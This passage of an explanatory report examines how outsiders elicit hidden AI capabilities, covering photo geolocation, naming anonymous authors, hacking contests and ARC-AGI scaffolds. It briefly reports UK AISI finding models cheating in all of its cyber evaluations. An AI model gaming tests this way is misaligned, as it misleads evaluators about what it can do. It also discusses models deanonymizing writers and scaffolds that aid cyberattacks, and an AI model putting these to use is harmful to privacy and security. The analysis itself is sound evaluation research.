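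OpenAI's safety report for o3 didn't cover using the model to identify where photographs were taken, according to TechCrunch. Within hours of the article, the company sent a statement that listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the uses of visual reasoning. All Things How reports that OpenAI also pointed to safeguards against identifying private individuals and to monitoring for abuse.

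The company already knew about the general skill. Its system card for GPT-4V, an earlier model that could read images, described 2023 tests of whether the model could, for example, name the city in a picture. Outsiders had also tested earlier models. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that his team had tried GPT-4V and GPT-4o on GeoGuessr in 2024, and Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat, who said that models had improved dramatically since Bellingcat's tests in 2023. *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports that when TechCrunch compared o3 with the older GPT-4o, GPT-4o gave the same correct answer more often than not.

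So the users of April 2025 mostly made an existing skill famous. OpenAI may even have trained o3 on it, as one of Alexander's readers suggested, because location puzzles are hard to solve but easy to grade. OpenAI may not have known how close o3 came to expert players, or how many people would want to use it this way.

### Anonymous text

The first reports of models recognising authors came from people using GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant, and it repeatedly attributed the draft to him. A programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link that contained her name. Both stories are second-hand, and neither includes a count of wrong guesses. A test of a chat model might miss this skill, because developers train chat models not to make things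 up, which can also make them less likely to guess a name.

By 2026 a chat model would guess who had written an unsigned text. Kelsey Piper tests every major new model on her own set of tasks, which includes guessing the author of her unpublished drafts. She reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

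Piper had turned off the model's memory and used a private mode. She got the same answer through the programming interface, and a friend got it on his own computer, so the model wasn't reading her name from her account. The draft was a political column, which limits the number of likely authors, so she then tried texts further from her usual work. Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also named her for the film review and the essay. The reasons the models gave were often nonsense, which suggests that the models made them up afterwards.

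Piper also tried texts by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude failed to identify them. Given a message that one friend had written in a private chat group, it named two other members, including Piper. She took this as a sign that friends pick up each other's style. A less impressive explanation is that Claude may simply tend to guess Piper for writing of a certain kind. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that Piper is famous enough in her niche to represent its whole style. One of her readers suggested that the model had seen earlier examples of Piper playing this guessing game.

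Tests on Piper's own writing can't show how often Claude is right when it names her. Suppose Claude named Piper for everything she wrote, and also for one in ten texts by 50 other writers with a similar style. Given one text from each of the 51, it would name her about six times and be right once. To measure its accuracy, someone would have to give the model many texts by many authors and count both the right and wrong names.

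A second writer's results give some support to Piper's. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, gave Claude three paragraphs of his own, and it identified him each time. ChatGPT and Gemini did too, so the skill wasn't limited to one company's model. None of the three recognised him in four drafts of his college application from 2003, even though the longest had 602 words.

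The closest formal work in Gwern's *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory* is a 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues on how language models can infer private facts about people. This privacy risk is related, but a model can infer a writer's home town or age without being able to name the writer.

Piper doesn't report any answer from Anthropic on whether it knew. Earlier stories about GPT-4 gave the company reason to suspect that a large model might recognise authors, but it may never have measured how well Opus 4.7 did. A fair test would need writing that isn't on the internet, by people who have published a great deal, and Piper had plenty of it.

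### What a user needs

Slatton and Piper each had a test ready before the new model came out, so neither found a skill by accident. Slatton's test was a task that GPT-4 had just failed, and Piper's used her drafts. A user like this needs to know some domain well enough to have a task in mind, and the first attempt may well fail. Slatton's failure with GPT-4 is an example of Gwern's point that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge.

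The user also has to give the model the task in a form it can handle. For chess, this meant using a particular notation and a model that would simply continue it. For photographs, a plain question was enough, and Piper's long prompt appears not to have improved the results.

The user also has to be able to recognise success. A model that plays bad chess moves loses to Stockfish, most people remember where they took their holiday photographs, and Piper knew who had written her drafts. If a model could tell from a job interview who would still be in the job five years later, even millions of users could easily miss the skill, because they would have to wait five years to check its predictions.

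This kind of success looks more common than it is because people rarely publish their failures. Suppose 10,000 people each try a new model on a favourite task, and one in a thousand finds something surprising. Ten people post about it, while most of the other 9,990 post nothing. Slatton was unusual in publishing his failure. Luck also adds to the apparent successes, since a model that placed one photograph in a hundred correctly by chance would produce about 100 impressive screenshots in 10,000 attempts.

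A famous post can also make a discovery look newer than it was. TechCrunch covered the trend of using o3 to locate photographs within days of the model's release, yet Goedecke writes that o3 had been out for two weeks before Piper's post without anyone noticing how good it was at this. His test of her prompt took about six hours and cost $15. By his account, nobody had tested the prompt while it was popular.

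## Hacking contests opened to outside teams, 2024 to 2025

Contests partly solve the problem of unreported failures because all entrants attempt the same tasks in the same hours, a computer scores their answers, and failures stay on the scoreboard. In 2024 and 2025, security researchers used contests, and tests built from contest-style problems, to compare what different teams could get language models to do.

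In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve computer security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a flag, a string of text that a team should be able to get only by solving the puzzle and that it submits for points. A puzzle might be a message encrypted with a badly designed cipher, or a program that prints the flag only when someone enters the right password. The format suits AI testing because a model can't easily fake a flag, and newly written puzzles can't be in its training data. But it simplifies hacking. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, point out that a contest puzzle always contains a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

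### Two scores that other teams raised

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), published in April 2024, is a set of security tests from Meta. In one part, models attacked small, randomly generated programs in the style of contest puzzles. The best model scored 5% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than fits there, and 24% on a more varied set of memory errors. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely, in their present state, to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

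Two months later, Glazunov and Brand raised the best scores to 100% and 76% with Project Naptime, a scaffold that lets a model work more like a human researcher. Meta's prompt had given the model a program and asked only for a machine-readable answer, so the model could not reason first or test anything. Naptime let it reason at length, look through the code, run its own small programs and see the results. Naptime also checked each answer automatically, so the model could make many attempts.

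The 24% and 76% figures are the best scores of different models. GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model that reached 76%, had scored 16% in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also re-ran Meta's prompt, which allows a fairer comparison for GPT-4 Turbo alone.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
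| Memory errors | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| Memory errors, corrected | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, a single attempt with Naptime did far better than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. On the other memory errors, Naptime barely helped on a single attempt and helped a lot only over many attempts. The re-run also used a more reliable way of detecting crashes, which alone had raised the score with Meta's prompt from 16% to 32%. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of these puzzles had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. The last row of the table shows the scores after they removed it. Meta had still underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, but by less than the jump from 24% to 76% suggests.

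Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the second re-test on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. In 2023, the researchers who built the set had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of them. After about five weeks of work on their agents, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported a 95% success rate, or 92% with GPT-4o as the only model (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

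Here too, the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Palisade left out 15 puzzles, mostly because they needed websites that were no longer available, and allowed five attempts at each of the rest. But Turtayev and colleagues also found a very large elicitation gap on a single model, GPT-4o. In a setup close to the original one, it solved 26 of the 85 remaining puzzles on the first attempt and 43 with ten attempts. With their best agent design and five attempts, it solved 79.

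Palisade made ordinary changes to the original setup, in which the model saw only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. Palisade showed the model the full history and much longer results, installed the software it kept trying to use, and gave it more turns. It also had the model write down its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. No single change accounted for most of the gain. When Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade removed the planning step from their best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview for the plan, it solved 78 puzzles instead of 81. With 10 turns instead of 30, it solved 77.

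Some of the 2024 successes may have come from memorized answers. The agents occasionally submitted the flag of a different puzzle, which suggests that OpenAI's training data contained some of the flags. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to guess flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles were probably easy. Memorization can't explain the whole gain with GPT-4o, since the same model had solved only 26 puzzles in the simpler setup.

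In both re-tests, one outside team did better than another, so neither compares users with the model's developer. As with the GPT-3 tests, a team devoted to one test had an advantage over researchers who were comparing many models. The closest thing to a developer's estimate is OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. Turtayev and colleagues say their results contradict the report's suggestion that such models can't do cybersecurity, but OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on other puzzles. Google DeepMind had tested its own Gemini 1.0 on InterCode-CTF, and the model solved 24 of 81 puzzles. Palisade used only OpenAI's models, so its 95% doesn't show how much more Google could have got out of Gemini.

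### AI vs. Humans

In March 2025, Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, held a live 48-hour event called AI vs. Humans. Anyone could enter an AI agent. The agents and human teams worked on the same 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The prize pool was $7,500, and 403 teams registered.

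The organisers had set the difficulty so that Palisade's own agent would solve about half the puzzles. By Palisade's count, four of the seven agents solved 19. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight did. So three months after showing that other researchers had underestimated models, Palisade underestimated them too, although part of the error may have been in judging how hard the puzzles were.

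The best agent came 20th. Palisade describes this as the top 5%, but that figure counts teams that registered but never took part. Only about 150 human teams were active, so 20th place was closer to the top eighth. However, 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles, so 20th was the highest place open to any team that missed one. The best agent was therefore the fastest of the teams that solved 19 puzzles.

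Three entries each solved 19 puzzles after very different amounts of work. One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent, another spent 17, and the third entry was an off-the-shelf coding agent. Seventeen hours may have been enough to get everything out of the models of early 2025. It's also possible that the 500-hour agent might have solved much harder puzzles if the contest had included any.

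*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from the makers of the winning agent, CAI, takes the cluster of AI teams at 19 as a sign that agents had reached their ceiling on this type of puzzle, so that only speed still separated them. It is at least as likely that the teams clustered there because the maximum score was 20. Every AI team failed the same puzzle, which was also the one that the fewest human teams solved. Hack The Box offered several guesses about why the agents failed, including that they couldn't inspect a program while it ran, but didn't confirm any of them. If the agents only lacked a tool, they might have solved that puzzle too with a better scaffold.

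### A developer enters the same contest

Palisade had also recruited an entrant from a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable models. The laboratory was evidently Anthropic, which describes its entry in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). Anthropic's agent also solved 19 of the 20 puzzles and finished 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams.

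Developers and outsiders rarely attempt the same new tasks in the same hours, with a third party keeping score. Even so, this result can't show who was better at elicitation, because two agents of different strength could both solve 19 of these puzzles. Anthropic's agent might also have been able to solve half of a much harder set when an outsider's could solve none of it, or the reverse.

The agents that solved 19 were ranked by speed, and the ranking is doubtful evidence even of that. Anthropic's researcher was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late, and CAI got its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come first among the AI teams if it had started on time. The result shows that Anthropic's access to its own model did not give it a large lead on puzzles of this difficulty, but it provides little evidence about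 harder ones.

Anthropic entered Claude in six other competitions that year, and in some it fell far short of a full score. Claude solved none of the puzzles in PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest contests. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 in the first hour and only two more in the following two days. These scores show the limits of what Claude did when Anthropic's staff ran it. Anthropic reports no outside team's results with Claude at these events, so it is unclear whether an outsider could have got further with the same model.

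The company's staff also ran into elicitation gaps. In PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, one researcher at first typed the puzzles into Claude's ordinary chat window. Claude progressed much faster once it had access to a computer with standard security software. In a separate contest about defending a network, Claude never managed to log on to one server, and a score from that server would have measured the scaffold more than the model. The server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters, which filled up Claude's working memory. The scaffold then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log on.

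### Cyber Apocalypse

Palisade also opened an AI track in Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box contest with 62 puzzles and about 8,000 teams. Scores varied more in this contest. The best agent solved 20 puzzles, which put it in the top 10% of teams. Palisade entered three agents of its own, which solved 5, 3 and 2.

A tester that relied on Palisade's agents would have concluded that AI could solve at most five of these puzzles, when an outsider's agent could already solve four times as many. This is stronger evidence for outside elicitation than the AI vs. Humans result, because the puzzles were hard enough to reveal differences between the agents. However, it doesn't compare outsiders with a model's developer, as Cyber Apocalypse isn't among the seven competitions that Anthropic lists. The scores alone also don't show how much of an agent's performance came from its scaffold and how much from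 the model inside it.

To put the agents' ability on a more general scale, Palisade used the human results to rate puzzles by how long they took people, a method borrowed from METR. The agents could reliably solve puzzles that took the median human participant up to about an hour. Collecting this many human times would normally be expensive, but the contest produced them as a by-product.

### Paying outsiders to find capabilities

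Palisade proposed that organisations testing models offer *elicitation bounties*, prizes for outsiders who get the best performance out of a model on a given set of tasks. They resemble the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. A bounty could give a tester many different attempts at the same problem for much less money than hiring the entrants would cost.

The low price is partly misleading, because even if the whole $7,500 had gone to the team that worked for 500 hours, it would have earned only $15 an hour. Most entrants must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity, publicity or an agent they had already built. Hacking has a large community that enjoys contests, so the same bounty for eliciting a different skill, such as planning chemical experiments, might attract far fewer people.

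UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offered pay closer to a professional rate. From November 2024 it ran a bounty for new tests of autonomous agents and for scaffolds that make agents perform better. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour for a successful test. The institute received more interest than it expected and extended the deadline.

Palisade invited nine AI security startups to AI vs. Humans, and none accepted. A company that sells a hacking agent could lose much more from a poor public ranking than it would gain by winning a few thousand dollars. If the best agents stay away, the winning score is still a lower bound on what the models can do, but someone may already have done much better in private.

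The best methods may stay private even when their owners compete. A contestant only has to submit flags, and a company with a better scaffold has good reason to keep its design secret. The organiser would then learn that a score is possible without learning how to reproduce it on the next model. UK AISI dealt with this by offering to buy or license the scaffolds. It would make sense for an elicitation bounty to do the same, and to pay more to a winner who hands over a working agent.

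A more serious objection is that a bounty pays people to make models better at something harmful. A scaffold that solves more contest puzzles will probably also help with some real attacks, and its maker can keep using it after the contest. This risk seems tolerable in cybersecurity, because companies already build such agents to find flaws before criminals do, and a few thousand dollars adds little to that effort. The argument would be much weaker for biological weapons, where an open contest might create expertise that hardly anyone had. A tester could still pay for elicitation in that field, but would need to choose the participants and keep their methods secret.

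An open contest also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, because giving several hundred teams access would itself be a release. A bounty fits better into a staged release, where a small group of vetted teams could compete before everyone else gets the model. Larger prizes can attract many participants. A 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and UK AISI drew 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes, though its entrants were trying to bypass safeguards rather than find capabilities.

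### Contests since then

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, the model scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, on capture-the-flag puzzles and couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. About a week after the release, XBOW (2025), a company that sells automated security testing, accepted these results but argued that a good scaffold, rather than a person, could provide the missing aid. XBOW had a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a scaffold, but its point is sensible, since a model that fails unaided may do quite well in the software that customers use.

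Palisade then entered GPT-5 in three live contests, adding almost no scaffold of its own. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *GPT-5 at CTFs* how they pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a short standard prompt, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an answer failed, they showed the model the error message.

| Contest | GPT-5's place | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 |
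| CorCTF | 49th | 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 |

GPT-5 finished between two of the world's top ten teams at ASIS, one of the year's hardest contests. It solved one cryptography puzzle there in 35 minutes, while the median human time was almost six hours. That gap is probably exaggerated, because human times were counted from when the organisers published the puzzle, and a team might have spent hours on other puzzles first. Still, an outsider no longer needed weeks of agent design to do well, because ChatGPT and Codex already provided much of the scaffold, including tools for the model to use.

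Scaffolds still made a difference in early 2026. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 12 combinations of scaffold and model on new puzzles from a live contest. The best combination cost $96.32 to run and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams. Agents with a fixed or restricted set of tools got stuck early. With weaker models, all the scaffolds performed about equally badly, so a good scaffold can reveal what a strong model can do but can't make up for a weak one. This may be why the gap between what careless and careful testers find can grow as models improve, even if each model is easier to use than the last.

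The contests are becoming less useful as a measure of what models can do. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written after the company attended a contest in San Francisco, reported that organisers now struggle to design puzzles because the usual kinds suit language models so well. Human teams use models too. Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of the participants doing so at one event in 2025, so beating "human teams" no longer has a clear meaning. UK AISI now also tests models on a simulated company network, a much longer task than a single puzzle.

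The scores from 2024 and early 2025 thus show how far testers could underestimate the models of that time, but they are a poor guide to current models. Evaluators in 2026 also risk overestimating models. In July, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag doesn't necessarily prove that the model solved the puzzle as intended. The institute also found that recent open-weights models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A scaffold built for a closed model may therefore soon work with an open-weights model, which no developer can withdraw.

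## ARC-AGI puzzles, 2024 to 2026: outside scaffolds and the developer's own

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people can solve but on which language models scored close to zero for years. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has run competitions on the tests since 2024 and verifies scores. Developers and outsiders both enter, often with the same models, so the published scores show the elicitation gap over a longer period than any one hacking contest does.

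An ARC-AGI puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by letting every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A computer marks an answer as correct only if every cell is right. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

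Scores are comparable only within one set of puzzles. Anyone can download the public set with its answers, so people can tune their systems on it. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set, but it has to send those puzzles to companies' models over the internet, so they could leak.

### GPT-4o and 2,048 programs

In June 2024, about five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got the model to solve several times as many ARC-AGI puzzles as it could with a plain prompt. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that his method raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% on the semi-private set and from 9% to 42% on the public set.

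Greenblatt asked GPT-4o for a Python program that would turn the first grid of each pair into the second, rather than for the finished grid. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 such programs for each puzzle, according to ARC Prize, and Greenblatt ran them on the example pairs, where the right answer is known. If the rule is that coloured cells fall, one program might move every coloured cell to the bottom row. It would pass any example with at most one coloured cell in each column, but if a column held two, one would overwrite the other. GPT-4o then revised the most promising failures, in this case perhaps by stacking the cells. A program that passed the examples could produce the answer for the new grid.

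This works because a program is easy to check. Suppose only one in 500 of GPT-4o's programs for some puzzle is correct. A single attempt would almost certainly fail, but 2,048 attempts would include a correct one about 98% of the time, and testing the programs on the puzzle's examples would usually identify it.

The plain GPT-4o scores come from one attempt per puzzle, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but a second attempt would hardly have closed a 38-point gap. The inference budgets differed more. Chollet and his co-authors estimate that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which implies a gain of a little under three points each time the number of programs doubles.

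In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 18% on the semi-private set, much less than Greenblatt, an outsider, had got from an older model with his scaffold. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test, reports that o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on the same set, so anyone could now beat Greenblatt's score without writing a scaffold.

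### Twenty-nine answers and three judges

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are harder and often combine several rules. In late 2025 the best commercial model on its own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. The company Poetiq had reached 54.0% with a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9% on its own, at about a sixteenth of the cost of Poetiq's system.

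Johan Land, an independent researcher, had spent several months developing a scaffold on earlier models. He moved it to the new models in December and submitted it on the 15th. On 3 February 2026 ARC Prize announced that the scaffold had scored 72.9%, the highest verified result at the time. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) lists the scores on the semi-private set as of that day.

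| System | Built by | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's scaffold | Outsider | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high setting | OpenAI | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's scaffold | Outsider | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | OpenAI | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | Google | 45.1% | $77.16 |

Land's scaffold collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle, stopping after the first eight if they largely agree. Some answers come from models given the grids as numbers, some from models given pictures of them, and some from programs the models write. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the 29, Gemini seven and Opus one. Land wanted answers that differed, because on the hardest puzzles most attempts make the same mistake. He distorted the pictures slightly, since the models did worse with perfect ones, possibly because they went back to reading the grid cell by cell.

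Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the answers with the reasoning behind them and picks two. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the scaffold submits the two grids with the most points. On one puzzle, the judges chose the only correct answer, which a simple vote would have missed because 12 answers agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another.

Land studied the judges' work on the public set, which has 167 grids to solve. At least one candidate answer was right for 144 of them, but the scaffold submitted a right answer for only 128. Simple voting would have solved about eight fewer than the scaffold did. The models could therefore produce more right answers than Land's judges could recognise, and a user with an independent way to check answers would have got more right answers from them.

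On 12 February, nine days after the announcement, a new version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the semi-private set. Land had submitted his scaffold almost two months earlier, so Google took longer than nine days to catch up.

Google may also have had an advantage in training. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) calls this a strong sign that the training data included plenty of ARC material, whether or not Google intended it. A developer can train a model on millions of similar puzzles, whereas Land could change only the prompts and the scaffold. Some of the difference between 72.9% and 84.6% could therefore come from training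 on similar puzzles rather than from better elicitation.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the model's number, squared, with a cap for models that need fewer actions than people. A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%. Because the ratio is squared, fairly modest improvements in play can raise the score a lot. For example, a scaffold that halves the number of actions can quadruple the score.

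At release, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize excluded custom scaffolds from its official ranking, partly because of a trial it had run with Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of one game, a scaffold raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such scaffolds are no use for measuring progress towards general intelligence. The 97.1% still matters for judging what users could do with a model, although part of the skill may have come from the person who wrote the scaffold. In the extreme case, all of the skill can come from people, as with a program ARC Prize published that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

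OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and short notes, and once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

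The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. However, OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. OpenAI also offers the settings to outside programmers, so its advantage was knowing which ones mattered for the model's performance, not exclusive access to them.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same simple setup for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

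| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. A tester who responded to the low Standard scores only by raising the reasoning effort would have missed most of what the model could do.

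The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, including Sol, whose 7.8% comes from the same harness and the same games. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, because it comes from a setup closer to the one OpenAI's customers use. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison combined the progress from one model to the other with the effect of changing the harness.

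ARC Prize knew that its Standard harness was basic, and had good reasons for using the same one with every company. The harness still left a large elicitation gap, which this time the developer's methods closed. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an outside scaffold, PRO-LONG, where Astra could execute code and wrote its own maze solver for one of the games. But once a model has scored 99.9% on this test, no scaffold can meaningfully improve on that.

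### Has training closed the gap?

Since 2025 some people who work on AI safety have argued that the elicitation gap has shrunk since GPT-4, or at least hasn't grown. They point to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Greenblatt's method also had a model make many attempts, and kept those that passed a check. If training does this in advance, the finished model may need only one attempt, and a scaffold can add only what training missed.

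The argument covers tasks like those used in training, at roughly the same inference budget. Its supporters accept that someone who spends far more on each task might get results 6 to 12 months before ordinary use would. They also make an exception for messy tasks whose results are hard to check, since training can't easily reward success that nobody can measure.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI partly support them. About ten months passed between Greenblatt's result and the release of o3, which beat it without a scaffold. Land's lead over Google lasted about two months from his submission. Land expects systems like his to have a smaller advantage over their best single model as models improve. But two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and training on similar puzzles may have shortened the second lead.

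The gains from outside scaffolds did not decline when measured as a share of the puzzles the model had failed. Greenblatt's scaffold solved 40% of the semi-private puzzles that GPT-4o had failed. Land's gain was equivalent to 42% of those that GPT-5.2 had failed, although he also used two other companies' models. He spent about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 alone, so his result fits the argument's allowance for larger budgets. But OpenAI's own more expensive version, GPT-5.2 Pro, cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and gained only 1.3 points. A larger budget wasn't enough by itself, and Land's gain also depended on how he spent the money.

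The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the argument less well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which doesn't verify results by default, lists outside scaffolds that had reached 38.1% and 63.1% on the public games by May 2026. In August, Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels. Agno also got 96.42 from Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the help of manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The same month, Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a machine-written news digest that doesn't identify the set of games. Perfect scores on public games are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, but gains this large don't suggest that scaffolds have stopped mattering.

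Reinforcement learning may bring out a skill under the conditions used in training, which would reconcile these results. Sol and Astra had learned to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they played much worse when the scaffold removed it. A clever prompt may therefore add less than it did in 2020, while a tester who leaves out something the model depends on can badly underestimate it. The developer knows the training conditions best, but an outsider can often copy them if the developer discloses them.

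Useful methods also move from outsiders to developers. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which began outside OpenAI before the company trained o1 to reason in steps. A scaffold may therefore seem to add little to a new model because the developer has already built in the previous scaffold's method, but someone could still discover another. Critics of the argument add that few people can name a useful technique before someone invents it, so failing to think of one is weak evidence that none remains.

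ARC-AGI can't test the exception for messy tasks, because every puzzle has a correct grid and every game has levels to win. A better example is Anthropic's experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Claude ran it badly, and Anthropic thought that clearer instructions and better business tools would have prevented many of the mistakes. For such cases, supporters of the argument suggest making the cautious assumption that, with better elicitation, a model could do the messy task as well as it does the tasks it trained on. That would guard against underestimating Claude's ability to run a shop, but someone would still have to decide which coding or mathematics problems are as hard as running one.

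## Open Erdős problems, 2025 to 2026: amateurs, mathematicians and laboratories

Unlike an ARC-AGI puzzle, whose author knows the answer, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer, so a model can't have memorised the solution unless someone once published one that has since been forgotten. Since late 2025, hobbyists, mathematicians and AI companies have tried language models on the same public list of open problems.

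Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of questions, mostly about whole numbers and finite collections of objects. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems there, 652 unsolved. Anyone can paste one into a chatbot, and the site's forum records who posted what. But the problems vary greatly in difficulty, and some listed as open turn out to have old solutions.

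Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A computer can also check it if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker confirms that every step follows, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask.

### Old solutions and a false start

The first success was a literature search. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to look for papers when it found one that settled a supposedly open problem. Scientific American reports that he contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, and that together they used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11.

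In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The solutions were all already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5's ability to search the literature was useful, and a mathematician outside OpenAI had noticed it in his own work. But the post seemed to credit GPT-5 with a different capability, inventing proofs.

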